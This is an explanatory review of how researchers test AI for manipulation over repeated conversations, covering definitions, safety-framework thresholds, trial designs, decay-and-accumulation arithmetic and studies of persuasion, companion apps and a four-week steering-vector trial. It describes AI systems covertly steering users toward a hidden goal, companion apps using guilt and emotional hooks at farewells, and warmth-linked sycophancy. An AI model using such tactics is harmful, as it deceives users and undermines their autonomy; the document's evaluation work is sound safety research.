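# Testing whether AI can manipulate people over many sessions: repeated-contact trials, product-user panels and simulated users

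## What is multi-session manipulation, and what would a test of it have to show?

Multi-session manipulation is the manipulation of one person toward one goal over several separate conversations. Suppose someone talks to an AI assistant every evening for a month, mostly about meals, bills and how the day went. Without the person's knowledge, the company running the assistant has instructed it to get them to move their savings into a particular investment fund. On most evenings the fund doesn't come up. The assistant is friendly and remembers to ask about their sister's operation. Now and then it mentions that inflation eats into savings accounts. In the fourth week it recommends the fund.

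Someone who read any one of those thirty conversations might find little wrong with it. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes the best evidence on AI persuasion as coming from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and then check whether their views have changed. These experiments cover one session, meaning one continuous conversation separated from the next by hours or days. To test for manipulation across sessions, researchers have to follow the same people, or stand-ins for them, for days or weeks.

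### Persuasion, manipulation and the line between them

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what people believe or do through communication. Rational persuasion does this with reasons the person can examine and reject. Manipulation does it by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) roughly follow this scheme, treating manipulation as one harmful kind of persuasion. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, uses "persuasion" only for the rational kind and contrasts it with manipulation. The choice of words matters little, except that "persuasive" in a headline about AI can have either meaning.

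Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main positions. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason, for instance because the target never notices it. Nagging and guilt trips don't fit this definition well, since people usually notice them. Others define manipulation as trickery that gives the target a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. A third group defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

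Nobody in that example lied. A person who has talked to an assistant every evening for a month could be in the patient's position and put money into the fund partly to avoid spoiling the relationship. A test that only checked the assistant's statements for falsehoods would miss this. The working definition above covers the case because it includes exploiting a weakness, similar to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It is unclear whether deception and pressure have anything deeper in common. The book chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews attempts to find a deeper connection and raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

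Manipulation is harder to test for when the assistant has its hidden goal but mentions only true facts, chosen because they favour the fund. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that merely selecting accurate information might be manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of this case in one condition of their experiments, where the model had a covert goal but was also instructed not to deceive anyone. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change in belief doesn't show which kind of influence caused it. A shift in belief is therefore evidence of persuasion, but to show manipulation, a researcher also has to examine how the model caused the shift, which in practice means reading the transcripts.

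### Capability, propensity and harm without a goal

Researchers measure a model's capability to manipulate, meaning what it can do when someone makes it try, by instructing the tested model (the AI under assessment) to manipulate people and seeing whether they change. They measure its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted, by giving it an ordinary task and counting how often it uses manipulative tactics.

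A model can use manipulative tactics more often without being better at changing people's minds. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade, but Google found no evidence that it was better at changing people's minds. The newer model would therefore have ranked as the more dangerous manipulator in a test that counted only tactics, but not in one that measured only changed minds.

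A model's willingness to follow a harmful request is also distinct from its capability, though the two are easy to confuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for positions on topics such as radicalization. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never did. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Several models substantially raised belief in the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Those refusals are good for users as long as they hold, but they don't show how persuasive GPT-5.2 would have been if it had complied. Anyone who obtains a model's weights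 (the numbers that make it work) may also be able to remove its refusals.

Harm can also arise with no goal behind it. Someone may start to consult a chatbot about every small decision, or see less of their friends, because the chatbot is pleasant and always there. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, manipulation always involves a "process harm", damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and may or may not lead to an "outcome harm". Unintended dependence is an outcome harm without the manipulative process. It deserves study, and a manipulator could exploit it later, but on its own it doesn't show that a model manipulated anyone.

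### What a test over many sessions looks for

In the savings example, the assistant does two separable things over the month. It gains the person's trust, and it gradually shifts their view of savings accounts.

Relationship-building means gaining a person's trust, attachment or reliance over repeated contact, which someone may later exploit. A test would first have to show that these feelings grow more among people who talk to the tested model than among similar people who talk to an ordinary assistant. A likeable product could also produce that result, so to count the relationship as a means of manipulation, the test would also have to show that it affects people's decisions. On day 30, for example, researchers could have two groups receive the same recommendation to move their money, one from an assistant that had spent the month befriending them and the other from an assistant that had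 stayed businesslike. If many more people in the befriended group moved their money, the relationship would be the likely reason.

Gradual steering means moving beliefs or choices in one direction by small steps across sessions. To show it, researchers would need to measure people repeatedly and find them drifting toward the hidden goal and away from a comparison group. A before-and-after survey can't distinguish gradual drift from one large shift in the first conversation that then lasted. The steps may also be too small to detect individually. A study of a single conversation would miss a shift of half a point on a 100-point scale, but thirty such shifts would total 15 points if they accumulated. They might not, because people forget and may start to notice the hints.

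Spreading the effort over a month might also add nothing to its effect. To find out, researchers would want another group that hears the same arguments in one sitting.

### Why developers and governments want the measurement

Several AI developers now check new models for dangerous capabilities, and some include manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. To apply such a rule, regulators need to know how these practices affect people, and some effects may take weeks to appear.

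Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it has "manipulative capabilities sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". The change must come about as people interact with the model, in situations that Google has identified as high-stakes, and it must be reasonable to expect extra harm on a severe scale as a result. "Extra" here means compared with a world without generative AI. This wording is from version 3.1, dated April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the newest edition in late September.

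Google labels the threshold exploratory and doesn't define "substantially" numerically or specify how many interactions it covers, or over how long. A month of evening conversations fits the wording at least as well as a single chat. When Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold, it tested effectiveness in a study of 610 people, in which those who used the chatbot had one conversation with it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again includes an assessment against the threshold.

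Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds is an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is an inability claim, meaning a developer's argument that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do the damage. To support it, the developer needs evidence that the model would fail to manipulate people even if someone seriously tried to make it do so and gave it good instructions, a memory of earlier conversations and enough time. Evidence that the model behaves well in ordinary use doesn't support the claim.

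Google recommends only moderate protection of such a model's weights, partly because the harm would unfold relatively slowly. Slow harm gives society longer to respond, but it is also the kind that a one-conversation test is most likely to miss.

### Three ways to measure it

In a repeated-contact trial, researchers randomly assign people to versions of an AI and have them talk to it many times. For the savings example, they would recruit volunteers, give half of them the assistant with the hidden goal, and survey everyone before, during and after the month. This is the most direct way to learn whether the assistant caused a change, but it is slow. Akbulut and colleagues also consider it indefensible to inflict real harm on participants, so these trials have to use milder stand-ins, such as a small donation or a signature on a petition.

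A product-user panel follows the same users of a real AI product over time, through surveys, usage logs or both. These people chose the product themselves and use it for their own purposes, which a trial can only imitate. The weakness is that researchers don't assign users to different conditions. If heavy users of a chatbot trust it more than light users do after three months, using it may have increased their trust, or they may have used it more because they were already more trusting.

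A simulated user is a language model that researchers instruct or train to play the human side of the conversation. Researchers can simulate a month of contact in minutes, and the tested model can attempt harmful manipulation without hurting anyone. However, people may not react as the simulated user does. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used simulated users to measure how often the model attempted manipulation and human participants to test whether the attempts worked.

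### Reading a result

A trial of the savings assistant might randomly assign 100 of 200 people to use the assistant with the hidden goal. The other 100 are the control group, who show what would have happened without the hidden goal. They get the same assistant without that goal. If they had no assistant, the comparison would mix the effect of the manipulation with the effect of having a chatbot around for a month. Because assignment is random, any differences between the groups at the start, in wealth, loneliness or anything else, are due to chance.

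At the end everyone rates the fund from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the other group 56. Six points is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's ratings vary, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures that variation. If the SD is 20, the effect size is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3 SD.

With only 200 people, some of that difference could be luck. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, or 0.02 to 0.58 SD. The assistant's true effect could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to large.

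If both groups had averaged 50, the interval would run from −5.5 to 5.5 points, and a true effect of a quarter of an SD would still be compatible with the data. A trial can find no effect simply because it was too small, so for an inability claim, the upper end of the interval matters more than the estimate in the middle.

Participants have plenty of time to drop out over a month, and this attrition makes all this worse. If 30 people leave the hidden-goal group and 10 leave the control group, and the averages among those who remain are still 56 and 50, the interval widens to roughly −0.2 to 12.2 points, which now includes zero. The estimate may also be biased. If the 30 left because the hints about the fund annoyed them, and they would have rated it at 50 like the control group, then the average effect on everyone who started is 4.2 points, or 0.21 SD. The estimate could equally be too low,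 if the people who quit had moved their savings and felt foolish about it. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the groups are still comparable after people drop out.

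## What do single-session studies leave unmeasured?

The usual experiment on AI persuasion is like the savings trial but takes place in one sitting. People rate a belief from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot once and rate the belief again, while a control group does something else between the two ratings. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

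Their finance experiment resembles the savings example. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a stable fund and a riskier one, both fictitious. Some then exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had instructions to argue for one of the funds. The control group flipped over cards with investment arguments instead. Everyone then divided the money again and decided whether to stake a small bonus on the result. The other experiments used the same design with public policies and food supplements.

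The control cards were also one-sided, so these experiments measure what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material, which may be less than the conversation's full effect. The model added most in finance, less in public policy and least in health. In health, the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every comparison.

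The researchers told one version of the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another version only the goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. The version told to manipulate did better on a few finance and health outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, and those that maligned other groups tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade someone. As in Google's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more manipulation didn't reliably mean more success, so researchers can't estimate the effect of a month of conversations by counting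 tactics in the transcripts.

One conversation can have a large effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, with prizes of up to £1,000. On UK policy questions, the AI moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale and the elite debaters moved them about 8, relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity.

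Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A persuader who can talk to someone repeatedly doesn't need the speed, since three slow conversations can hold as many claims as one fast one. Whether the slow conversations would be as persuasive depends partly on how much of each one's effect remains when the next begins.

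### How long one conversation lasts

To find out how quickly an effect fades, researchers contact participants again and repeat the survey. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total and conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. In a follow-up survey a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. This estimate covers only GPT-4o and the participants who came back.

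The follow-up to the contest with human experts took place a median of ten months later. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an attitude shift that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

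Changes in moral judgments may fade more slowly, although the evidence comes from much smaller studies. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to raise or lower some of the ratings. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower averaged 7.5 at the start, 7.0 just after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. The paper describes the effect as strengthening over time, but the drop from 7.0 to 6.8 was not statistically significant.

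The design also complicates the result, because the chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, lowering high ratings and raising low ones. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway when people repeat them, and the control ratings wouldn't show the same drift because they already averaged about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

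In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss twenty dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. Afterwards the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations (SD) in their leaning toward rules and by 0.98 SD in their leaning toward consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, roughly 60% and 75% of their original size.

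All of these follow-ups measure how long the effect of one attempt to persuade someone lasts. Some people in the political experiments had several conversations, but within each experiment these were on different issues. Nobody went back to the same people to push the same belief further, so the follow-ups don't show whether the effects of repeated attempts add up.

### Whether the doses add up

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose each session moves a person *s* points toward the goal, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. After the first session the total is *s*. By the second, *rs* is left and the session adds another *s*, which makes *s* + *rs*. The third brings it to *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s*. After *n* sessions the total is

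*s*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *s*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If nothing fades, *r* equals 1 and the total is simply *ns*.

A single-session experiment that finds a 5-point shift is consistent with very different totals after 20 sessions, even if every session adds the same 5 points. If 40% of the accumulated shift survives from one session to the next, the total is about 8 points, and further sessions add almost nothing because each one only replaces what the person has lost since the last. If 90% survives, the total is about 44 points.

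The one-month follow-up, where about 40% of the effect remained, gives a value of *r* only for sessions a month apart. It doesn't show that repetition adds little when sessions are more frequent. If an effect fades at a steady daily rate and 40% is left after 30 days, then about 97% survives each day, and 20 daily sessions would total 76 points. If the effect instead drops to 40% overnight and then stays there, a single *r* no longer describes the fading. Each session then leaves 2 lasting points, and the total just after the twentieth is 43. A survey at one month can't distinguish these patterns. To estimate the effect of a manipulator who talks to someone every evening, researchers would need to measure what is left the next day and at several points after that.

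The formula has no ceiling, so it gives a shift of 76 points even for someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale and can move up by only 50. People near the end of the scale, or with firm views, may stop moving much earlier. The formula also assumes that *s* is the same in every session. In the experiments above, the model argued its case for a whole conversation, whereas the savings assistant mentions inflation now and then, so its *s* on a typical evening would presumably be well below 5.

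The value of *s* is also unlikely to stay constant. Each session may add less than the one before if people get used to the arguments or the assistant runs out of new ones, or more if people come to trust the assistant. The table shows hypothetical totals when the first session adds 5 points.

| Survives to the next session | Effect of each new session | After 1 | After 3 | After 6 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
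| 40% | constant | 5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 90% | constant | 5 | 13.6 | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| 90% | 20% weaker each time | 5 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 5% stronger each time | 5 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 20.4 |

When each session is 20% weaker than the last, the total peaks at 13.5 points after six sessions and is back near its starting value after twenty. An experiment that surveyed people only after the first and last sessions would miss the rise. When trust makes each session slightly stronger, the total reaches 20 points even though most of the effect fades every time. A single-session experiment measures only the first column, which is the same in every row.

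There is little evidence on which way *s* moves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied sponsored book recommendations in a single shopping session and left open whether repeated shopping might build trust and amplify the effect, or make people more sceptical. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for growing trust. In that study, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Perceived competence and closeness rose with repeated exposure, which mattered more than whether the chatbot had personal information about them. But the chatbot had no hidden goal, so it isn't clear that the closeness would have made it more persuasive.

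A study can repeat its sessions and still not measure whether their effects accumulate. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from 770 Italian adults, each of whom discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants rated how far the conversation had changed their views. Those ratings can't be added up to get the total change, because a person could report a large change one week and a large change back the next. The study also had no comparison group that went without the conversations. Researchers have begun to run longer experiments with other designs, including a month-long trial with a single-exposure comparison group and an eight-week experiment in covert persuasion.

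### A longer conversation as a substitute for a relationship

A cheaper approach is to build some rapport within one session and see whether manipulation then works better. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tried something close to this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In five popular apps, 37% of farewells drew a reply that the researchers classed as manipulative, such as one that made the user feel guilty about leaving.

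In their Study 3, 1,160 Americans chatted with an AI companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. The companion either said goodbye neutrally or replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. People who got the second reply stayed longer and wrote more. The length of the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how long people stayed or how well that reply worked.

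This is fairly good evidence that ten extra minutes of chat don't matter much for this tactic. In Study 2, which used the same hook, people stayed an average of 98 seconds after it, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. If staying times varied as much in Study 3, the difference between long and short chats would be uncertain by about 18 seconds either way. The longer chat could therefore have made people stay slightly longer after the hook, but probably not much longer.

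Study 3 by De Freitas and colleagues reveals much less about rapport. It measured people's curiosity and enjoyment, but not how close they felt to the companion. Among those who got the neutral goodbye, expected enjoyment of chatting further averaged 58 out of 100 after the long conversation and 56 after the short one, so the extra time may have created hardly any bond to exploit. The hook also works by making people curious, which a stranger can do. Begging someone not to leave probably depends more on a relationship, and the researchers suggest that much longer or more intimate contact could strengthen tactics that rely on guilt or obligation. In Study 2, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, as one would expect if people rarely feel guilty toward a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier.

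Over repeated contact, people can also leave for good. In Study 4, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a companion responded to a goodbye, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 when the companion pleaded that it existed only for the user, and 74 when it grabbed the user by the arm. Both tactics kept people talking longer in the live chats of Study 2. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that a tactic that works in one session could make people stop using the app altogether. The curiosity hook kept people longest in Study 2, but those who read it in Study 4 were no more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral reply.

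## Does repeated contact make people attached to an AI?

The longest conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on companion apps lasted about 15 minutes, probably too short for a bond to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and varied how much it behaved like a friend. The team comes mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their study is a good example of what a repeated-contact trial can and can't measure.

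### Four weeks of weekday conversations

Each session lasted 5 to 10 minutes, so someone who attended all 20 spent 100 to 200 minutes with the AI. Kirk and colleagues randomised three things independently.

The AI's relationship-seeking behaviour varied across five levels, from cold to warm. At the coldest level, the AI was formal and impersonal. At the warmest, it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and gradually told the participant more about itself. Half the participants talked about emotional and personal topics such as health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated UK policy. For half the participants, the AI had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest it started afresh every day.

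That makes 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. Because the assignments were independent, Kirk and colleagues could still compare everyone who discussed emotional topics with everyone who discussed politics, with about 1,000 people in each group.

After each session, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. The main measure was "separation distress", or how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Other questions covered how well the AI seemed to understand them, how much they relied on it and how comfortable they felt telling it personal things.

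In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same versions of the AI, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about five weeks later. In the month-long trial, 1,996 people had at least one conversation and 91% of them reached the final day, with no sign that dropout differed between versions. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks, which helps explain the low dropout and makes the design expensive.

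### Adjusting the warmth with a steering vector

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make an AI warmer, rather than putting instructions in its prompt. A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to these to push everything the model writes toward a particular trait, or subtract to push it away from that trait.

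To find the right numbers for the vector, the researchers generated thousands of examples in which the same message had two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. This requires access to a model's internals, so they used Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights are public. They set the strength with a multiplier, λ. Values of 1 and 0.5 add all or half of the vector, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and −0.5 and −1 subtract half or all of it.

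The vector gave finer control than prompts. Kirk and colleagues had another model rate how relationship-seeking each reply was, from 1 to 10. Raising λ by one unit added 2.39 points, while an equivalent change in the prompt added 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

Users can also change a prompted model's assigned behavior through conversation. The researchers tested this by asking models, midway through a conversation, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. The prompted models' scores shifted by about four points. The steered model's scores, at strengths slightly beyond the trial's range, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This stability is important in a month-long trial because a participant who found the cold version dull could otherwise ask for a warmer one and in effect change groups. The unmodified model at λ = 0 shifted much as the prompted ones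 did, so the main analysis compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Participants may therefore have become attached to the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them. A manipulator could use both warmth and sycophancy, but the trial can't separate their effects.

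The strengths used in the trial were not far from those of real products. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 in the same way, and the median 2025 model behaved like Llama at a strength (λ) of about 0.28.

### Average effects and changes over time

With up to 20 ratings from each person, Kirk and colleagues could ask how large a treatment's effect was over the month and also whether it grew or shrank. They used a single regression for both, an equation that predicts each rating from the person's group and the point in the study:

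*Y*ᵢₜ = β₀ + *f*(λᵢ) + β₁*P*ᵢ + β₂*D*ᵢ + β₃*t* + γ₁λᵢ*t* + γ₂*P*ᵢ*t* + γ₃*D*ᵢ*t* + γ₄λᵢ*P*ᵢ + γ₅λᵢ*D*ᵢ + *u*₀ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ*t* + εᵢₜ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y*ᵢₜ | The rating that person *i* gives at time *t*, counted in sessions or weeks |
| β₀ | The starting level for someone with the unmodified AI, no memory and political topics |
| *f*(λᵢ) | The effect of relationship-seeking at the start, which can follow a curve |
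| β₁*P*ᵢ and β₂*D*ᵢ | The effects at the start of having an AI with memory (*P*) and of emotional topics (*D*) |
| β₃*t* | The change over time for someone with the unmodified AI, no memory and political topics |
| γ₁λᵢ*t* | How much the effect of relationship-seeking grows or shrinks with each session or week |
| γ₂*P*ᵢ*t* and γ₃*D*ᵢ*t* | How much the effects of memory and of emotional topics grow or shrink |
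| γ₄λᵢ*P*ᵢ and γ₅λᵢ*D*ᵢ | Whether relationship-seeking works differently with memory or with emotional topics |
| *u*₀ᵢ and *u*₁ᵢ*t* | How far this person's own starting level and trend differ from the average |
| εᵢₜ | Whatever variation is left |

The average effect of a treatment is the difference it makes to the predicted ratings, averaged over the month. The γ terms containing *t* describe how that difference changes.

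β₃ and γ₁ support different conclusions. If sadness at parting rises by two points a week whichever version people have, the AI may be the cause, but so may the season or the approaching end of the study. Influences like these should affect the warm and cold versions about equally. If sadness rises faster with the warm versions, random assignment makes the AI's behaviour the likely cause.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions then fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points each time. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, it shrank by almost 7 points, to about 4. The gap averaged 7.4 points over the month, but that figure alone doesn't show that most of the initial advantage had gone by the end. The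 average λ is 0.75 for the warm versions and −0.75 for the cold ones, a difference of 1.5, so γ₁ is about −0.36 ÷ 1.5, or −0.24.

### Less appealing but sadder to leave

People stayed attached to the warm versions even as the appeal of those versions faded. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week overall and slightly faster with the warm versions. The coefficients imply a gap between warm and cold of roughly 4.7 points in the first week and 7.4 in the fourth.

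This widening gap is the trial's most direct evidence that a warm AI makes people more attached the longer they use it, but it isn't very strong. It only just reached statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The overall rise came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations for good, and a regression that fits a straight line makes a late jump look like steady growth. Being sad that the week's conversations are over also means something different in the final week, because no more will follow. People may have grown attached gradually and noticed only at the end, or the prospect of losing the AI may have caused a sadness that hadn't been building up.

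Some signs of a deepening relationship declined over the month. Participants rated the warm versions 10 points higher than the cold ones on how well the AI seemed to understand them and how connected they felt to it, but these ratings fell in every group, and fastest with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues relate the overall pattern to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Participants didn't find the warm versions any more helpful than the cold ones, and the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health over the month (estimated effect 0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

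The effect of conversation topic grew more clearly over time than the effect of warmth. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. The difference in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts more than doubled, from 4 points to 9. This widening suggests that talking about worries makes people increasingly comfortable sharing them, though some difference between the groups was to be expected.

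Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmer setting, λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine puts people off when it overtly displays emotion or claims lived experience.

Because people can exaggerate feelings on a questionnaire, the trial ended by letting participants choose between leaving at once and spending extra time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 among those who left at once. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence that some participants felt attached than that the AI's warmth was the reason.

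### After one conversation and after a month

Some effects appeared in the month-long trial but not in the single-session study. After a month, people who used a warm version of the AI scored 5.8 points higher than people who used a cold one on whether they would seek AI companionship in future, and 4.9 points higher on the belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings. In the single-session study, the differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was statistically significant. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, or roughly 44% of people compared with 28%.

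Kirk and colleagues recruited separately for the single-session and month-long studies, from the same pool of online volunteers, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other. People who sign up for a month of chatting with an AI may be lonelier, more curious about AI or less busy than people who sign up for half an hour, so the difference in goodbye rates is only a correlation. The comparisons between warm and cold versions are sounder because assignment was random within each study. But the difference between 1.3 and 5.8 points cannot be attributed to the extra sessions alone, since people who volunteer for a month might respond more strongly to a warm AI from the first day.

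Timing is another problem. People in the month-long trial answered the questions about companionship and consciousness right after their last session, while people in the single-session study answered them about five weeks after theirs. The single conversation could have had an effect that faded before they answered.

There is evidence that a single conversation can immediately make people more likely to prefer an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Straight afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This preference may need repeated conversations to last.

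A better test would recruit everyone for a month and randomly assign some of them to have only one conversation, on either the first day or the last. Comparing people who had repeated sessions with the last-day group would show what the earlier sessions added, and comparing the two single-session groups would show how much of one conversation's effect fades over the month.

### Memory and the "dependency" profile

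In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on how participants felt about it. They noticed the difference, rating the memory version 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember and the other version 33. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional health. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, and more conscious, by 4.5. Memory may have added little because the warm versions already gave participants the impression that the AI knew them. Even when the warm versions had no memory, participants rated them 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

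Memory could still help a manipulator. The model in this trial used it to make conversation, but a model with a goal could also use it to keep track of which arguments had worked on someone and which worries they had mentioned.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose liking for the AI and wanting of it moved in different directions. They fitted one trend line to each person's liking (ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was) and another to their wanting (separation distress). Both rose for 45% of participants, both fell for 18%, and 14% liked the AI more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder to leave, which the researchers describe as signals of dependency formation.

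That figure is easy to misread because the main classification uses only the direction of the two lines. Someone whose distress rose by a point counts the same as someone who dreaded the end. If both lines were random noise, equally likely to go up or down, a quarter of participants would fall into this category. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more informative because this noise affects every group. About one more person showed the profile for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had a warm version and emotional topics instead of a cold version and political topics.

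### Trials with commercial chatbots

If warmth makes people attached, trials with real products should show a similar effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 981 people whom they had asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, also analysed how people use ChatGPT outside experiments. In the trial, they randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics.

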